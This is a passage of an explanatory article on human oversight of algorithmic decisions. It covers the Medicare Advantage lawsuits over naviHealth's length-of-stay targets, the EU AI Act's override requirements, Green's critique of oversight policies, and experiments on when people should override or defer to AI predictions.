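The patients' lawyers opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add it and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days after that ruling, UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations and noted that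 the court had not certified a class, meaning that the case did not yet cover other patients (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Under a scheduling order issued in May, the case would be ready for trial around December 2027, but that date may slip (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

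The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana alleges that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the 1% target. Its source is STAT's reporting, so the allegation is not independent evidence. Humana responded to the lawsuit by saying that only physicians make its denials. In August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky let the case continue, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) lists fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith among the surviving claims. In July 2026 the two sides were still asking to change the timetable for deciding whether to certify a class, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

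### New rules for insurers

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. A clinician must first reassess the patient. CMS can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members.

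Some states have passed similar laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only physicians and other qualified professionals to decide whether care is medically necessary. State laws can do little for Medicare Advantage patients, however, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans.

These rules govern the final decision, but a length-of-stay target influences case managers before that point. A physician could review every denial, as the rules require, while case managers still avoided approving extensions in order to meet the target. To prevent this, regulators would also have to examine how insurers evaluate their staff.

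Relaxing a rule may not remove the pressure either. In November 2023, naviHealth gave staff who handle admission requests more freedom to approve them. One employee told STAT that managers then asked for a spreadsheet of approvals for patients who already lived in nursing homes. The employee refused, saying that managers could not offer "the open door" and then monitor every approval. A naviHealth spokesperson said they were unaware of any such instruction. A list of only approvals would draw attention to requests that staff wrongly approved and omit those they wrongly refused.

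### A nurse and a sepsis alert

Fear of a penalty can influence a reviewer even if the employer says there is none. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An algorithm flagged one of her patients as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She believed it had not accounted for his leukaemia, but she said overriding the alert required a physician's approval and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a small risk of infection, and the test was negative.

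UC Davis replied that it recommends the blood test but does not require it. It said nurses who disagree should use their judgment and contact the physician, and that it would discipline a nurse only for something "blatantly against standards of care". The two accounts are closer than they seem, because both involve a call to a physician and a nurse may not know in advance which mistakes the hospital would consider blatant.

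Unlike naviHealth's target, the penalty Beebe feared would apply only if the override turned out to be wrong. In the model, the penalty raises *O* instead of *k*, so a nurse who was certain that the alert was false would still override it. A high threshold for overriding may also be sensible for sepsis. If missing sepsis does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, a nurse should skip the test only when more than 98% sure that the alert is false (50/51). The negative result therefore does not show that testing was a mistake.

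Other nurses report stricter rules. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of these, 17% said they could override the AI, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The survey does not show how often the nurses were right.

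### Loan officers who disagreed selectively

A field experiment on lending suggests a way to improve overrides without setting a target for them. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes loan officers who worked with a highly accurate algorithm. The experiment varied whether the officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation, although the article's introduction says they were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations.

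Officers who saw these factors made better overrides, though they did not disagree with the algorithm much more often. Their disagreement helped when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. Overriding too often made decisions worse. In the useful overrides, officers mainly approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

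A limit on the number of overrides would not have captured this improvement, because the officers changed which recommendations they rejected. naviHealth's training material told case managers to ask a useful question when nursing homes objected to a discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" Sometimes there was a good answer. An association of care providers told the Senate about a patient whose prescription called for 16 more days of intravenous medicine after the 13.2-day stay that nH Predict had estimated. A case manager who approved the full treatment would have used up the 1% allowance for about 1,600 days of predicted care.

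## The EU rule that a human must be able to override

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires that people be able to override any "high-risk" AI system. It covers many more decisions than the similar US federal rules, which require a clinician to review an insurer's denial of care. Article 14 sets out how companies must design high-risk systems, and Article 26 sets out how organisations must use them. Neither article applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed both until December 2027 at the earliest.

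### What the two articles require

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these include many systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. These products include medical devices, so this group should include much of the software that reads mammograms.

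The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

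- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These clauses cover what overseers are able to do, but set no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with an on-screen warning. Such warnings made no difference to Skitka's students and removed only part of the harm in Vicente and Matute's experiment. The clause also mentions only over-reliance, although overriding correct recommendations can do as much damage.

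A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Allegheny County required extra approval to reject a recommendation, whereas this rule requires extra work to accept one. In the model of override costs, adding a burden *k* to following the machine lowers the threshold for overriding it to (*O* − *k*) / (*F* + *O*). With *F* = *O* = 10 and *k* = 4, the threshold is 6/20, or 0.3, so a reviewer would reject a match they thought had a 40% chance of being wrong. The lower threshold seems sensible where a false match could lead to an arrest.

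The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and organisations that use an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Deployers may otherwise organise their own staff and resources for oversight as they choose.

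### When the rules apply

The EU changed the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were late. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026.

| System | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
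| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as older if the first unit of that model was on the market or in use before the relevant start date. A company can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammogram system in 2029 that was not designed for the oversight the law describes.

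The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals would still have to assign oversight to competent people.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended law does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

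### Overrides without a record or protection

Neither article requires anyone to record an override or give a reason for it. Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these may not show what the reviewer decided or why. An organisation that keeps them for only the minimum six months could also delete them before learning whether an override was right. The NHS mammogram evaluation counted cancers over 39 months, and Allegheny County's model predicted events up to two years ahead.

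Requiring a reason for each override would create a better record, but it would also discourage overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. In the override model, a burden of *k* = 4 on overrides alone raises the threshold to 0.7, but adding the same burden to agreement returns it to 0.5.

This creates much more paperwork, since reviewers agree far more often than they disagree. Prescribers who had to give reasons typed only about five words on average. The same book also suggests auditing a sample of agreements, which would take less of the reviewers' time and reveal accepted errors that no one would otherwise look for.

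The articles do not mention protection for staff either. An employer that disciplined a reviewer for an override would arguably have failed to provide the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires, and national employment law might also protect the reviewer. But a performance target like naviHealth's would be a difficult case, because staff would be able to override the AI but would still have a reason not to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a reviewer's ability to override without harming their career as part of their authority. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly argues that override rights must be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available".

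Guidance could settle some of this before 2027. The Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on both articles, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has written its own on Article 14.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the tasks these policies give them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, since an agency can point to the human reviewer when someone questions the tool.

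The second step also concerns blame, because if the reviewer has the final decision, vendors and agencies can blame a bad outcome on the reviewer, who may have had neither the time nor the information to prevent it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites the work of M. C. Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The developer's licence had a similar effect in the Alabama heart-screening case.

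Green's first step is right about many of the reviewers studied so far, but it is too sweeping as a general claim. Allegheny County's call screeners compensated for many wrong scores, and about 10% of the judges in Angelova's study did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Working conditions also matter. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Giving the same overseers more time would address that problem.

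Green proposes that institutions, not individual reviewers, should be the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool. Article 14 does not explicitly require such evidence, although a regulator could argue that nobody can call oversight "effective" without testing it. One such test would be to plant errors, as Neely suggests for hospitals.

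### Legitimacy, appeals and unusual cases

Human oversight has purposes other than accuracy. Green acknowledges the argument that officials need discretion because fixed rules cannot anticipate every situation and people are entitled to due process when the state makes decisions about them. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to hear their side, explain the decision and have the power to change it. An algorithm would not meet that need just by making fewer mistakes on average.

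People can also help with unusual cases, and average accuracy does not measure that benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists an Indian court judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, among rules that rely on people to handle exceptions. A clerk can recognise someone whose worn fingerprints a scanner cannot read, even if the scanner is better than the clerk at matching ordinary prints.

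These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not require that person to check every recommendation. A hearing after an objection might serve the purpose better than a quick glance at each file. However, few people object, as with Medicare Advantage denials. A reviewer who routinely agrees with the machine does not provide a real hearing either, so this defence of oversight still depends on reviewers being willing and able to disagree.

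### Students who could adjust a prediction

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their experiment on what happens when people are allowed to adjust an algorithm's output. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

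When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the algorithm over the human 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions. However, their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to make smaller changes.

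This is the opposite of what an emergency brake should do, but the students may have had no way of knowing which estimates were badly wrong. If a person with a weak profile did brilliantly on the test, the estimate would be far off, but nobody could tell that from the profile, so accepting it would not be overreliance. Lack of information doesn't fully explain the result, though, because students who were only guessing should have adjusted large and small errors about equally often. The estimates with the largest errors may have looked especially plausible.

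The students also lacked the kind of extra information that helped Allegheny County's screeners, so letting the students adjust the estimates was unlikely to improve accuracy.

Greater use of the algorithm may still be worth some loss of accuracy. In this experiment the alternative was an equally accurate human, so choosing the algorithm more often brought no gain. Suppose instead that people are right 60% of the time alone, 80% with a fixed recommendation, and 78% when they can adjust it. If allowing adjustments raises the share of people who use the algorithm from 66% to 73%, overall accuracy is 73.1%, compared with 73.2% without adjustments, so the extra use almost exactly offsets the mistaken adjustments.

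### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

An alternative is to give people only some of the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) works out which cases an AI should decide alone and tests the answer on fact-checking.

In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and received 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20. Each statement was shown with the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

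The method compares people's accuracy when they see the AI's prediction with the AI's accuracy alone. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of right answers that people give after seeing *x*. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *V*(*x*) is lower, people are making the answers less accurate, and the AI should decide alone.

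People did worse than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and better when the probability was in between. When the AI's probability was 50%, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. The best division of work was therefore to automate the cases with low or high probabilities and have people decide the rest.

In September 2024 the researchers tested this division and several alternatives on a new group, with each person working under all of the policies.

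| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Dividing the cases also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. An organisation could let reviewers spend some of the saved time on the difficult cases.

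### Why people gave the AI too little weight

If people had given the AI's probabilities their proper weight, they would have done at least as well as by following the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of the mistakes people made with the AI's help came from combining the evidence badly. The main cause was overconfidence in their own research, not distrust of the AI. For example, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the small remaining neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

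Professionals may differ from the fact-checkers. In earlier research, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists weighed their own information fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight. On a scale where 1 is roughly the right weight for independent evidence, the radiologists gave 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's. The fact-checkers gave 1.6 to their own evidence and 0.8 to the AI's.

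These findings are compatible with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice, because the same reviewer can accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Suppose an AI is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and ten of them are wrong. A reviewer who corrects four of the wrong answers, accepts the other six, and overrides 12 of the 90 right ones ends up with 82 right answers, compared with 90 for the AI. A study of only the ten wrong answers would show serious overreliance. But over all 100 answers, this reviewer would do better to defer more often, so Article 14's warning about over-reliance could make their results worse.

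The accuracy argument for involving people also weakens as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates of how people respond to AI to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of work between people and the model would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every case with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would treat the new model's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's.

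### When dividing the cases would be lawful

Fact-checking is not among the uses that DLA Piper lists, so Article 14 would probably not cover the system in the experiment. Even for high-risk systems, the article does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification. An automated decision could comply if people monitored the system and could stop it or reverse its results. A decision that took effect immediately and could not be undone would be much harder to justify.

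The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a bigger obstacle. Its Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision or the law authorises it, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, but they had not become law by summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

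An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every automated decision. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, cited by Spatola, argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that people nominally make. A law that accepted any human approval could therefore encourage the quick, routine agreement that Green criticises. Openly automating some cases and giving reviewers more time for the rest might protect people better.

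### When it would be wise

The method needs a large set of cases with known answers, both to calibrate the AI and to measure how well people do. Agarwal and colleagues had almost 42,000 labelled statements. A court could not assemble an equivalent set for bail decisions because it has no outcomes for the defendants it detains.

The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An AI that is 95% sure a mammogram is normal would miss a cancer in one of every 20 such cases, which no screening programme would accept. The method can use other measures of loss, but someone has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary scan, which can't be worked out from the AI's accuracy.

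A more serious danger is that an AI can be confident and wrong. Allegheny County's staff investigated many of the calls that faulty software had scored too low. If the county had automatically closed every low-scoring call, nobody would have been there to notice the fault. An organisation that automates the cases where its AI is confident should therefore send a random sample of them to reviewers who cannot see the AI's answer. A sudden rise in disagreements between these reviewers and the AI would reveal a fault, as it could have with the heart-sound AI.

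Some of these risks are smaller if the AI decides alone only in the person's favour. The American rules for insurers allow this because they require a clinician to review denials but not approvals. Software could extend a nursing-home stay when the need was clear, and clinicians would review the doubtful cases and every proposed refusal. The insurer would pay for any mistaken extensions, but no patient would lose care before a person had looked at the file.
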